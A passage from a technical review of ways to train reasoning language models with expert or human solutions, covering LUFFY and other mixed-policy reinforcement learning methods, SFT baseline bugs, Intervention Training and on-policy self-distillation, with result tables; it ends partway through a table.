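where γ is 0.1. The slope of this function is γ/(π + γ)², so the weight on SFT's update changes from π to

γπ / (π + γ)²

For a token with probability 0.01, this gives 0.001/0.0121, or about 0.083, roughly eight times its weight without shaping. The table shows the weights for other tokens, before multiplication by the advantage.

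| Model's probability for the expert's token | SFT | Without shaping | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0098 |

Shaping gives the most weight to moderately surprising tokens, with a peak at a probability of 0.1. It makes the update for a one-in-a-thousand token almost ten times larger, but that is still less than 1% of the update under SFT. Human solutions probably contain more of these very unlikely tokens than DeepSeek-R1's traces do, since Yang and colleagues found that their reference solutions had a higher average NLL.

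Shaping raised the average on the six tests from 44.4% to 47.8%. The average rose to 50.1% when Yan and colleagues also removed clipping, GRPO's limit on how much one round of updates can change the probability of a token in the model's own rollouts. Neither change helped when they applied it to reinforcement learning without expert traces. They reported averages of 44.1% for SFT on the same traces and 48.2% for SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

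Yan and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 25,000 problems that were hard for it. The model's reward fell to zero under ordinary reinforcement learning but rose steadily with LUFFY.

The Qwen model also learned much of the teacher's wording. Yan and colleagues compared its solutions with DeepSeek-R1's using BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. The score was 44.8 after LUFFY, 57.5 after SFT and 8.8 after ordinary reinforcement learning. The model copied less after LUFFY than after SFT, but a model trained with LUFFY on human solutions might still pick up their terse style.

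### Choosing when to use the expert

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) describes several later methods that combine the two kinds of training differently.

- ReLIFT alternates between them. It collects problems that the model fails during reinforcement learning, runs SFT on expert solutions to those problems, then resumes reinforcement learning.
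- HPT decides for each problem. If every rollout fails, it uses SFT on the expert solution, and otherwise it uses GRPO.
- SRFT applies both losses to every batch and adjusts the balance between them according to the model's entropy.
- Prefix-RFT has the model complete the opening of an expert solution, then trains it on the opening and the completion together.

In experiments with HPT, plain SFT worked at least as well on the expert's text as off-policy reinforcement learning did. SFT's stronger update can matter a great deal when the model assigns the text a very low probability. *From Memorization to Absorption* (Hou, An and colleagues, 2026) used mixed reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3-4B new facts. The same model wrote the expert answers with the source document in view. The paper replaced the importance-weighted term with SFT's update multiplied by the advantage. The model averaged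 35.1% on questions about the new facts, compared with 20.4% with LUFFY's objective and 1.8% with plain GRPO.

This result may not carry over to reasoning. A model can't derive an unfamiliar person's nationality, so it has to learn to produce the exact answer. In a human proof, an unlikely token may be part of the key idea or just part of an unusual phrase, and its probability doesn't show which. If the token gets a small weight, the model may not learn the idea, but a large weight also teaches the phrasing, which is part of why SFT on human solutions is risky.

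Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use the expert only where the model is uncertain. Their method, MENTOR, draws each token of a guided rollout from the mixture

(1 − w) π + w π*

where π* is the expert model's distribution. The weight w grows with the model's entropy at that position, up to a maximum of 1. The model therefore writes routine passages mostly by itself, and the expert has more influence where the argument could go several ways. If a guided rollout fails, MENTOR ignores it instead of penalising it.

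Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.7% on nine tests when trained with MENTOR, and 42.8% with either LUFFY or ordinary reinforcement learning. The LUFFY model also overused words such as "okay" and "wait". But MENTOR needs a stronger model that has the same vocabulary as the student and can give next-token probabilities after anything the student writes. A written human solution doesn't provide these probabilities. The mixed decoding of Mendes and colleagues works with written solutions because, instead of a stronger model, it uses a copy of the student that has the solution in its prompt.

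Human solutions can also help indirectly. *Think Outside the Policy* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shows the model a worked solution to a different problem, taken from the MATH training set, before it makes an extra attempt. If that attempt is correct, it replaces one of the eight ordinary rollouts. Because the model wrote the attempt, the importance ratio can be calculated without estimating a human author's probabilities. The method improved average scores by up to 4.1 points over GRPO. A solution to another problem may suggest a useful approach, but it often won't contain the idea needed to solve the current one.

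### Entropy collapse and explosion

*MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines LUFFY with a hint taken from the start of the expert's reasoning. The model completes the hint, and the completed solution takes the expert's place in the group. The hint contains all of the expert's reasoning for the first 50 training steps, then gradually shrinks to 10% of it. If the completed solution gives a wrong answer, the full expert solution replaces it, so the group always contains a correct solution.

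Without this replacement, entropy rose sharply, training collapsed and the average on the six mathematics tests fell from 49.1% to 46.2%. Zhong and colleagues also treat the completion as expert text, although the model wrote it, because the prefix leads the model into arguments it would rarely reach alone. The tokens it writes there have lower probabilities than in its ordinary rollouts. When they trained on completions as ordinary rollouts, responses became excessively long late in training.

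Entropy may collapse because standard GRPO limits how much training can reinforce unlikely tokens. It stops reinforcing a token once a round of updates has raised its probability by 20%, so a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can still rise to 1. Likely choices can therefore become certain while rare ones grow slowly. Raising the limit to 24% kept MOER's entropy stable.

LUFFY removes the limit, which can cause the opposite failure. When Zhong and colleagues made four updates from each batch of rollouts instead of two, the model drifted further from the version that had generated them. Some importance ratios became very large, LUFFY's entropy rose sharply, and its performance collapsed partway through training, while MOER remained stable.

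The weight a loss gives to unlikely expert tokens also affects entropy. Prefix-RFT trains only on the fifth of expert tokens where the model's entropy is highest. This excludes most of the unlikely tokens, and entropy collapsed when Zhong and colleagues used that loss in MOER. LUFFY's loss gave unlikely tokens more weight and led to high entropy. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the update from MOER's own loss is about 2% as large as SFT's, compared with 8.3% for LUFFY's. Zhong and colleagues regard all these losses as softened forms of SFT.

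The benefit in mathematics was small. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, again with DeepSeek-R1's traces, MOER averaged 49.1%, compared with 48.6% for ReLIFT and 48.4% for LUFFY in the same experiments. Its lead was somewhat larger on three general tests, where it scored 59.0% and both of the others scored 57.3%.

### Two bugs in the baselines

Limozin and colleagues found that many of these methods looked good partly because they were compared with faulty SFT. The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, training software often splits a batch into small parts, adds up their gradients and then updates the model. From September 2024, a DeepSpeed setting that moves the optimizer's work from the GPU to the CPU silently dropped the gradients from every part but the first.

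The other bug was in how training software averaged the loss. OpenRLHF, which Yan and colleagues used for SFT, averaged the loss within each part of a batch and then averaged those averages. If one part contains 1,000 tokens and another 4,000, each token in the shorter part counts four times as much as each token in the longer part, when all tokens should count equally.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and then together, retraining Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times in each condition. Models trained with the faulty software averaged 48.3% on six tests, five of them in mathematics. Correcting only the loss raised the average to 49.1%, and correcting only the optimizer raised it to 53.4%. Correcting both raised it to 54.0%, close to the 53.8% for models trained in verl, a separate framework. The mixed methods ran in verl, so the DeepSpeed bug lowered only the SFT scores they were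 compared with.

SRFT's baseline had a different weakness. Its developers used a tenth of the learning rate and twice the batch size used for LUFFY and ReLIFT. When Limozin and colleagues ran SFT with SRFT's settings, they got only 48.3%, compared with 53.8% with the LUFFY and ReLIFT settings.

The table shows average accuracy in mathematics, in percent, across six tests for Qwen and five for Llama. Limozin and colleagues did the April rerun, and Zhong and colleagues did the October one. In the Llama column, the scores for SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT come from the original papers.

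| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, published | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, April rerun | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, October rerun | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | – | 48.8 | 48.6 | 15.6 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | – | 44.3 | 17.0 |
| HPT | 52.7 | – | – | 21.5 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | – | – | 16.2 |
| Corrected SFT | 52.2 | – | – | 33.9 |
| Corrected SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | – | – | 43.7 |

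On the Qwen model, corrected SFT followed by reinforcement learning beat the best mixed method by 3.8 points. On the Llama model it led by 22.2 points, and SFT alone was far ahead of every mixed method. Limozin and colleagues attribute the larger gap to Llama's weaker mathematical training. SFT first taught the model to solve many of the problems, so reinforcement learning began with about 60% of attempts succeeding. With LUFFY and ReLIFT, the success rate started near zero and never passed 30%.

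The three scores for LUFFY on Qwen differ by almost four points, more than the gaps between most of the mixed methods. Rankings that depend on one or two points are therefore weak evidence of which variant is best.

The two-stage pipeline also did well with less computation. A shorter version, with 50 steps of reinforcement learning and a higher learning rate, averaged 55.6% on Qwen. It needed about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, compared with 6.7 × 10¹⁹ for LUFFY and 8.8 × 10¹⁹ for ReLIFT. By the same method, the full 500-step version would need roughly twice as many operations as LUFFY, so the shorter version is the fairer comparison. The shorter version still makes three passes over the expert traces, while LUFFY makes about 1.4 in its 500 steps.

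The mixed methods compare better on general tests. SRFT's published average on three tests of science and general knowledge is 62.5%, compared with 59.9% for the corrected pipeline of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. But Yan and colleagues had reported only 44.8% for the uncorrected version on the same tests, so the correction removed most of the apparent damage to general ability.

The comparison has other limits. Limozin and colleagues reran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each, and took the other scores from the original papers, which used a simpler prompt for Llama. ReLIFT's developers had not released their exact SFT settings, and HPT's developers had not described theirs, so the claim that the bugs affected those two baselines is partly an assumption. The comparison also didn't test whether applying a mixed method after correct SFT would improve a model further. The experiments cover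 only mathematics and two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

Even with these limits, the original comparisons don't hold. MOER appeared six months later, but its scores for SFT and for SFT followed by reinforcement learning match those published by Yan and colleagues on every test. Its reported advantage over the two-stage pipeline therefore depends on the old baseline. MOER's score of 49.1% is below the corrected score for SFT alone.

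### The case for human solutions remains open

All the methods in the table learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, and the two-stage pipeline does best because SFT on those traces works very well. SFT alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 19.0% to 52.2%. But SFT on human solutions can leave a capable model worse than before. The corrected comparison trained base models on about 46,000 traces. Collections of human solutions to very hard problems often contain only hundreds, and the models that need them have usually had much more training than base models.

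Mixed reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily work better with human solutions. Qu and colleagues tried to run LUFFY on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using the hard problems and reference solutions from their POPE experiments, but couldn't get it to train stably and left it out of their comparison. They give no scores or training curves and don't identify the cause.

Length may be one cause, because LUFFY's objective counts every token equally apart from its importance weight and advantage. Limozin and colleagues estimate that the expert traces average about 4,200 tokens and LUFFY's rollouts about 2,200. If all seven rollouts fail, multiplying tokens by the size of the advantage gives 3,675 for the expert trace (4,200 × 0.875) and 1,925 for the failures (7 × 2,200 × 0.125), before importance weighting. If a human solution had 300 tokens and the model's failed attempts had 7,000 each, the totals would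 be about 260 and 6,125. The update would then almost entirely push the model away from its own writing.

The choice of problems would make this worse. The model almost never solved them, so nearly every early group would contain seven failures and one expert solution. Importance weighting would further reduce the expert solution's share, because many of its tokens are unlikely under the model.

The training system may also have contributed. Qu and colleagues ran most of their experiments on software that generates rollouts while it updates the model, so some rollouts are stale, meaning they come from a slightly older version of the model. Zhong and colleagues found that LUFFY became unstable with stale rollouts even when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the expert solutions. If Qu and colleagues used the same system for LUFFY, human writing may not have been the main problem.

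Several changes could help separate these causes. Researchers could give the expert solution a fixed share of each update, whatever its length, or restore clipping on the model's own rollouts. They could also expand the human solutions before adding them, but would need to check the expansions, since the unchecked restatements in SuperRL made the model worse. A fair test would compare each version with corrected SFT followed by reinforcement learning, using the same model and human solutions.

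## Can a human solution be used to repair the model's failed attempts?

A failed attempt at a hard problem may be correct for dozens of steps before it goes wrong. In Yang and colleagues' Intervention Training (InT), the model compares its failed attempt with a reference solution, finds the first mistake and replaces that one step. It is then trained on its own text plus the replacement, and afterwards with reinforcement learning. In their tests, InT had a higher average score than any other use of reference solutions, but it beat reinforcement learning without solutions by only about three points.

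### Finding the first wrong step

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a failure penalizes the correct steps as much as the mistake. Working out which steps caused the result is called credit assignment. Prefix hints don't solve this, because they cover only the start of a solution and many mistakes come much later. When Yang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark the first error in failed attempts, more than 60% of these errors came after the 50th step.

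InT starts from a wrong attempt by the model being trained, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The same model then gets a prompt to act as an Olympiad teacher. The prompt contains the problem, the reference solution and the attempt, presented as a student's work in numbered steps. The model checks each step against the solution to find the first critical error, meaning a false statement or faulty inference that is not corrected later in the attempt.

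The model then writes one replacement step, called an intervention, in the student's voice. This step should sketch how to continue without revealing the answer. Only the first error needs replacing, because later ones often follow from it. Yang and colleagues rely on the fact that checking work against a known solution is easier than solving the problem, so a model may be able to correct an attempt at a problem it can't solve.

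Suppose the attempt to solve problem x consists of steps y₁, y₂, and so on, the first error is at step t, and the replacement is zₜ. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then raises

log π(y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ | x) + log π(zₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The wrong step and everything after it are left out. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems follows, with no solutions in the prompt.

InT resembles DAgger, in which an expert repeatedly corrects the learner's own attempts. But InT needs only one written solution per problem, because the model corrects the attempts itself.

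### A mistake and its replacement

One of the paper's examples is about an infinite sequence of integers that never settles into a repeating pattern. The task is to find the smallest possible number of different blocks of 2,025 consecutive terms. At step 14, the model wrote that a sequence with finitely many such blocks must eventually repeat. It relied on this assumption for about 130 more steps and concluded that the number of blocks must be infinite.

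The replacement for step 14 is a suggestion to consider a sequence of only 0s and 1s. It mentions the Fibonacci word, a sequence that never becomes periodic but has exactly k + 1 different blocks of length k, and includes the question of how one might construct such a sequence.

This replacement corrects the mistake but nearly gives away the answer, 2,026, because the model only has to set k to 2,025. It still passed the model's own check for leaks because 2,026 doesn't appear in it. Yang and colleagues discard replacements that contain the final answer, but that rule wouldn't exclude this one either. SFT on such a step may teach the model to recall a useful fact without deriving it, which is close to a rationalization shortcut.

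The model's explanation of the error was also confused. It gave sequences with infinitely many values as cases where the claim fails, but such sequences can't have finitely many blocks. The model still found the step with the error and suggested a useful correction.

### How often a replacement leads to a correct answer

Yang and colleagues tested the replacements before using them for training. They took 334 problems that the model had failed 128 times each and had it continue from several starting points. Unless otherwise marked in the table, Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote the replacements.

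| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Successful continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 40 | 0.10% |
| Attempt up to the error | 31 | 0.07% |
| Attempt including the error | 29 | 0.07% |
| Attempt plus a replacement written without the solution | 47 | 0.17% |
| Attempt plus a replacement written with the solution | 80 | 1.56% |
| Same, replacement by Qwen3-4B | 73 | 2.65% |
| Same, replacement by a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model | 101 | 2.87% |

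Removing the error alone made almost no difference. The replacement step raised the success rate about 22-fold, but most of that gain disappeared when the model had to write the step without the solution. So the expert's knowledge matters, even though it reaches the model through a single step.

The published numbers are inconsistent. Yang and colleagues report 32 continuations per problem, or 10,688 in total. Solving 29 problems would then require a success rate of at least 0.27%, but the table gives lower rates, which would fit 128 continuations per problem. The comparison still holds if every row used the same number of continuations.

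They also conclude that writing good replacements requires following instructions reliably as well as reasoning well. Their evidence is that Qwen3-4B, a model trained mainly for reasoning, often ignored the required format, and its replacements solved seven fewer problems. But its replacements also led to a higher success rate, so the evidence is mixed.

For the training set, the model wrote replacements for 4,048 hard problems, and InT kept those that led to at least one success in 32 continuations. Only 1,076 problems passed this filter, so InT could not use the reference solutions to the other 73%. On those problems, the model may have identified the wrong step as the error or written a poor replacement, or correcting one step may not have been enough.

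### Why training stops at the replacement

Replacements are usually under 200 tokens, while full attempts average nearly 7,000. If the first error comes halfway through an average attempt, the training text contains about 3,500 tokens that the model wrote without help and up to 200 that it wrote after seeing the solution, so about 5% of the text is off-policy. This explains why InT's training text had such a low NLL and left the model's entropy nearly unchanged. The off-policy share is larger when the error comes early, like the one at step 14.

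Yang and colleagues also tested which parts of the corrected attempt the model should learn from, using 235 problems from a public collection.

| Text used for SFT | Problems solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt up to the error, plus the replacement | 202 | 7.7% |
| Same, without checking that the replacement works | 196 | 5.1% |
| Replacement only | 162 | 2.9% |
| Attempt up to the error, replacement and a successful continuation | 111 | 2.3% |

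Training on the earlier steps helps because the replacement is useful only after them. If SFT doesn't reinforce those steps, the model may start the problem differently and make another mistake, which the replacement doesn't address.

It is more surprising that a correct continuation did so much harm. Yang and colleagues think training a model to copy one narrows what it can explore in later reinforcement learning. Qu and colleagues saw something similar when fine-tuning a model on its own completions made its entropy collapse. But the scores in the table were measured before reinforcement learning, so the harm was already present after SFT.

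Another cause may be that the replacement gets too little of the training. A continuation can run to thousands of tokens, so most of the training would go into an ending that the model wrote without help. Giving the replacement a fixed share of the loss would test this.

### Comparing ways to use a solution

The main experiment compares InT with four other ways of training Qwen3-4B-Instruct. People wrote most of the reference solutions, and Gemini supplied the rest. For full rewrites, which the paper calls self-reflection, the model saw the reference solution and its own failed attempt, then wrote a complete new solution. Every trained model then went through 400 steps of GRPO.

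The table gives scores in percent, using pass@1 for the first two tests and pass@8 for the next two. The five-column average comes from the paper and includes the training problems, while the last column averages only the four tests.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT Nov 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist | Training problems | Five-column average | Four-test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
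| None | 11.7 | 41.6 | 26.2 | 20.8 | 5.5 | 21.2 | 25.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 23.5 | 46.5 | 35.2 | 22.7 | 13.5 | 28.3 | 32.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with hints | 16.9 | 47.3 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 23.1 | 28.6 | 29.9 |
| SFT on solutions | 11.6 | 27.5 | 25.2 | 20.5 | 19.1 | 20.8 | 21.2 |
| SFT on full rewrites | 15.5 | 38.7 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 23.2 | 27.6 | 28.7 |
| InT | 25.6 | 49.8 | 36.2 | 28.2 | 28.8 | 33.7 | 34.9 |

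InT scored highest on every test except AMO-Bench, where full rewrites scored half a point higher. It beat plain reinforcement learning by 5.5 points on Apex Shortlist but by only 2.2 on IMO-AnswerBench, where each of the 40 problems used here is worth 2.5 points. The table doesn't show how much the scores vary between training runs.

InT also required more preparation than plain reinforcement learning, including about 130,000 continuations to check the replacements. The comparison would be fairer if plain reinforcement learning were given the same extra computation.

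Hints are slightly ahead of plain reinforcement learning in the paper's average because they scored higher on training problems, but they are two points behind on the tests. The hint run also used a different dataset, released by Qu and colleagues, which makes the comparison uneven. Yang and colleagues drew their own training set from a pool that included the 360 IMO-AnswerBench problems they had not reserved for testing. If the hint dataset lacked similar problems, that could explain why hints trailed plain reinforcement learning most on IMO-AnswerBench. On the other three tests, hints averaged 34.3% and plain reinforcement learning 34.8%.

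A separate comparison of hints and replacements, without training, also favored replacements by design, because it used 176 problems on which 16 hinted attempts had all failed. When the model continued its own attempt from just before the error, it solved 11 problems with a hint, 18 with a replacement and 25 with both. This doesn't show that replacements are better in general. The gain from combining them is more useful evidence, and it makes sense because a hint helps with the opening and a replacement can correct a later mistake.

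Full rewrites raised the score on the training problems about as much as hints did, but less than InT, and their average score on the tests was lower than that of plain reinforcement learning. Rationalization shortcuts are a plausible reason, because a model has many chances to state a result it has already seen when it rewrites an entire solution, compared with only one when it replaces a single step.

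Rewriting can still help prepare a model for reinforcement learning. In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026), the model writes whole solutions with the reference as a hint, then undergoes SFT on these and on correct solutions it found by itself. Starting reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model gave better final results than starting from the original one.

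### Does it work beyond one model?

Yang and colleagues also tried InT on their 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Gemini wrote the replacements, so this experiment doesn't test whether a small model can correct itself. After SFT and reinforcement learning on 64 problems, the model averaged 29.7% on seven tests, two percentage points more than reinforcement learning alone achieved with about 1,200 problems. On new problems as hard as the training set, pass@8 was 23.6% with InT and 15.9% without it.

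*MInTRL* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon and Boston University, inserts short corrections into the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. A judge reviews a mathematics rollout every 512 tokens, up to four times. If it finds an error, it removes the text from the erroneous step onwards and writes a correction of up to 64 tokens, and the model continues from there. The corrections stop after the first 200 of 500 training steps.

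In one experiment, the judge was the original Qwen3-4B-Instruct with a private plan of the solution in its prompt. The trained model averaged 52.3% or 48.5% on three mathematics tests, depending on how the loss treated the judge's tokens. GRPO averaged 47.3%. Chen, Tao and colleagues don't say who wrote the plans. They also picked each method's best checkpoint by its test scores and didn't include InT in the comparison.

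They then varied the amount of correction. Accuracy was highest when the judge wrote about 2% to 4% of the tokens, and heavy correction led to lower accuracy than no correction. This supports the idea behind InT that small repairs are easier to learn from than large ones.

The same approach has worked on agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that correcting a 9-billion-parameter model's rollouts during training turned many failed groups into successful ones early on.

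### When the model misplaces the error

InT depends on the model finding its own mistake, but Yang and colleagues don't report how often it picks the right step. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, measured this for OLMo-3-7B on coding problems, without a reference solution. They treated the judgment of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, as correct. About half the time, OLMo chose a step at or before the first error. Otherwise it chose a later step, which left the error in the text it continued from. When that text was free of errors, at least one of four new continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the error remained.

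A reference solution, a larger model or suitable training should each make errors easier to find. On two agent tasks, *SCOPE* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model located errors better than a 3-billion-parameter one on most measures. Fine-tuning improved both, and on one measure the fine-tuned smaller model beat the larger model that had not been fine-tuned.

A judge can also make a correct attempt worse. In an example from Chen, Tao and colleagues, the model fixed its own sign error and found the right value, −1. The judge rejected the fix and inserted a step with the wrong sign, and the model finished with 1. Their method rewards only the final answer, so this rollout received no reward. InT similarly discards replacements that never lead to a correct answer, but a faulty replacement can still pass if the model recovers from it.

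### Learning to recover

Because InT removes the wrong step, it teaches the model to avoid a mistake but not to recover from one. If the model writes in its attempt at the prime-number problem that p² leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, InT replaces the false line, so the model gets no practice at noticing the error.

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Your Own Mistakes*, keep the mistake and follow it with an explanation and a correction. They use a correct rollout by the same model as a guide, so the method works only on problems the model sometimes solves. They also first had to fine-tune Qwen3-8B on 45,000 examples so that it could write usable corrections. A human solution could replace the correct rollout on problems the model never solves. Yang and colleagues' prompt let Gemini place a replacement after the error to dispute it, but they didn't compare this with replacing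 the error itself.

InT might also work for proofs, where no program can check a final answer, because the model finds the error by comparing two texts, and skipping the check on replacements lowered the number of problems solved only from 202 to 196. But Yang and colleagues tested InT only on problems with checkable answers. Proofs would still require a way to identify failed attempts and to grade the rollouts in the reinforcement learning that follows.

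## Does a copy of the model that has read the solution pass on what the expert knew?

In on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), the model writes its own attempt at a problem. A second copy of the model, with the solution in its prompt, assigns probabilities to each next token in the attempt, and training moves the first copy towards them. Training on the model's own text removes most of the distribution mismatch. But the model seems to learn little of what the expert knew. When researchers removed the solution, or replaced it with the solution to another problem, most of the improvement usually remained. Models that trained on their own long reasoning often got worse.

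### A correction at every token

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced the method. The student, which is the copy being trained, sees only the problem x and writes an attempt y of up to 1,024 tokens. The informed copy is a frozen version of the starting model. Its prompt contains the problem, the solution s and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way, but it never writes anything. At each position in the student's attempt, it only gives probabilities for the next token, given what the student has written so far. The loss is

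(1/|y|) Σₜ D( π₀(· | x, s, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

where π₀ is the informed copy, π is the student, |y| is the attempt's length and D is the KL divergence. In DAIL, by contrast, the informed copy helps to write the training text.

Suppose the student has tried a few primes in the prime-number problem and has just written "Maybe look at". The probabilities are invented, and the last row stands for a single word.

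| Next word | Student | Informed copy | Term in the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| parity | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.18 |
| remainders | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.66 |
| something | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.11 |

The terms add up to 1.37. The update changes each word's score in proportion to the gap between the two probabilities, so the score for "remainders" rises by 0.7 units, and those for "parity" and "something" fall by 0.5 and 0.2. OPSD provides a signal like this at every token of a single attempt, while GRPO provides none from eight failed attempts.

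Zhao, Xie and colleagues found that the two copies' predictions differed far more on connecting phrases than on mathematics, so style dominated the training. They therefore capped each term in the divergence, and several later studies set the cap at 0.05. A term above the cap is constant, so it has no gradient. In the example, the cap removes the pull towards "remainders". If the informed copy gives a word 80%, the word's term stays below the cap only if the student already gives it at least 75%. If the software follows the published formula, OPSD trains the student on many mild preferences but not on the strongest ones, which may include the expert's key idea.

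Zhao, Xie and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on up to 30,000 problems from OpenThoughts, a public collection with solutions written by a stronger model. The table shows average accuracy in percent on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

| Model | Untrained | SFT | GRPO, best | OPSD, 100 updates | OPSD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
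| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

The "best" columns use the highest score from any checkpoint, which inflates both methods' scores. Each test has only 30 problems, so one more solved problem adds 3.3 points to the score. After a fixed 100 updates, the gain is clear for the smallest model, small for the largest and close to zero for Qwen3-4B. OPSD also generates far less text than GRPO, which sampled eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens per problem. However, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of the field, cites a measurement in which each OPSD update took nearly twice as long as a GRPO update.

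### What the student cannot know

Suppose four substitutions look equally promising for a certain kind of integral, and each is right for a quarter of the problems. The informed copy has read the solution, so it picks the right one immediately. The student can't tell which one is right, so it comes closest to the informed copy, on average, by giving each substitution a probability of 25%.

That does no harm by itself, since the student has to start somewhere. The harm comes from the next few lines. Because the informed copy has already read the solution, it gives a low probability to phrases such as "let me check whether this works", and the student learns to leave them out. A student that commits to one substitution solves a quarter of the problems, whereas one that tried them in turn and checked each would solve them all, after 2.5 tries on average.

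OPSD has a possible safeguard that SFT lacks. The informed copy reads the student's own attempt, so after a wrong substitution it could assign higher probability to "but" or "wait". The safeguard works only if the copy responds to the mistake.

Training with privileged information is older than language models. Robert and Qader trace it to work by Vapnik and Vashist in 2009 and describe two cases from robotics and related fields. In one, a driving program that saw the exact layout of the road successfully trained one that had only a camera, because the layout could be recovered from the picture. In the other, the learner can't recover what the expert knew, and imitation can produce provably poor behaviour, which researchers call the imitation gap. Mathematics falls between the two. The student can't see the right substitution in the problem but can find it by searching, which the informed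 copy doesn't need to do.

### Taking the solution away

In these experiments, the informed copy has the advantage of thinking mode as well as the solution. Qwen3 models can answer in thinking mode, writing a long private trace first, or in direct mode, without one. Zhao, Xie and colleagues had the student write its attempt in direct mode and the informed copy score it in thinking mode. The informed copy writes nothing, so it gets no extra time, but it assigns probabilities as it would in the middle of a long trace. A gain could therefore come from the solution or from the difference in mode.

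Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, separated the two. They trained the same three Qwen3 sizes on 3,200 OpenThoughts problems, three times per condition, with a thinking-mode copy that saw either the problem and solution or the problem alone. They tested the students on five recent competitions. In direct mode, the students whose copy saw the solution were ahead by one to two points after 20 updates. After 100 updates, the students whose copy saw only the problem were ahead by 1.4 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 15.2 at 4 billion and 8.6 at 8 billion, though the 1.4-point gap could be chance. In thinking mode, the differences were small and neither group was consistently ahead.

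Qiu and Agarwal call this reasoning arbitrage, meaning that the student learns to do in a direct answer some of what it could already do in thinking mode. Even that transfer was incomplete. After about 16 training passes over a small set of problems that the models had failed 16 times in direct mode, the models solved these problems in 3% to 7% of direct attempts, compared with 62% to 78% of attempts in thinking mode.

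Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found a similar result with 10,000 problems from NuminaMath. In direct mode, Qwen3-8B averaged 35.6% on four mathematics tests before training. It averaged 59.4% after training with a thinking-mode copy that had read the solutions, and 60.3% when the copy had not read them.

The student with the highest average in that experiment, 67.6%, learned from a direct-mode copy that had been given the solution to a different problem. This student scored 71.9% on AIME 2024, 61.7% on AIME 2025 and 42.2% on HMMT 2025. In the experiments of Zhao, Xie and colleagues, the untrained model with thinking mode on had scored 75.8%, 65.6% and about 44% on the same tests. The sampling settings differed, but a user could apparently have done slightly better by turning on thinking mode instead of training the model.

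The solution helped the smaller models in mathematics. When the copy ran in thinking mode, giving it the solution improved Qwen3-4B on all three competitions and Qwen3-1.7B on two of them. The solution didn't help either model in science, where Qwen3-1.7B did better without it on all three tests. Shrestha and Tessier trained each version only once, so some of these differences might not appear if the training were repeated.

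In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) tested their students mainly in thinking mode, where arbitrage can't explain the gains as directly. For each problem, they made six versions of the help given to the teacher, ranging from the answer alone to a full trace of about 4,900 tokens, all based on model-written OpenThoughts traces. After 100 updates, Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points on held-out problems when the teacher saw no solution, 1.7 when it saw another problem's answer, 2.4 when it saw the full trace and 3.1 when it saw a polished solution of about 500 tokens.

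So more than half of the largest gain needed no solution. The polished solution added a further 1.3 points (95% interval 0.2 to 2.4), but this was not significant after correcting for testing six versions. In a separate test, accuracy was about two points lower with the polished solution from another problem than with the right one, so the content matters a little. After 50 updates, a different model, SmolLM3-3B, had gained two points more with the full trace than without a solution, but by 100 updates it had fallen below its starting score in every condition.

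### Solutions to other problems

*Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the solution shown to the scoring copy has to be for the same problem. In the main 4- and 8-billion-parameter experiments, both copies worked in direct mode, so the scoring copy had no advantage from thinking. In most conditions, it was given a worked example from another problem, with a note that this was neither a solution nor a hint for the current one. The table shows Qwen3-4B's average score on the three competitions, in percent.

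| What the scoring copy saw besides the problem | Average |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, for comparison | 18.7 |
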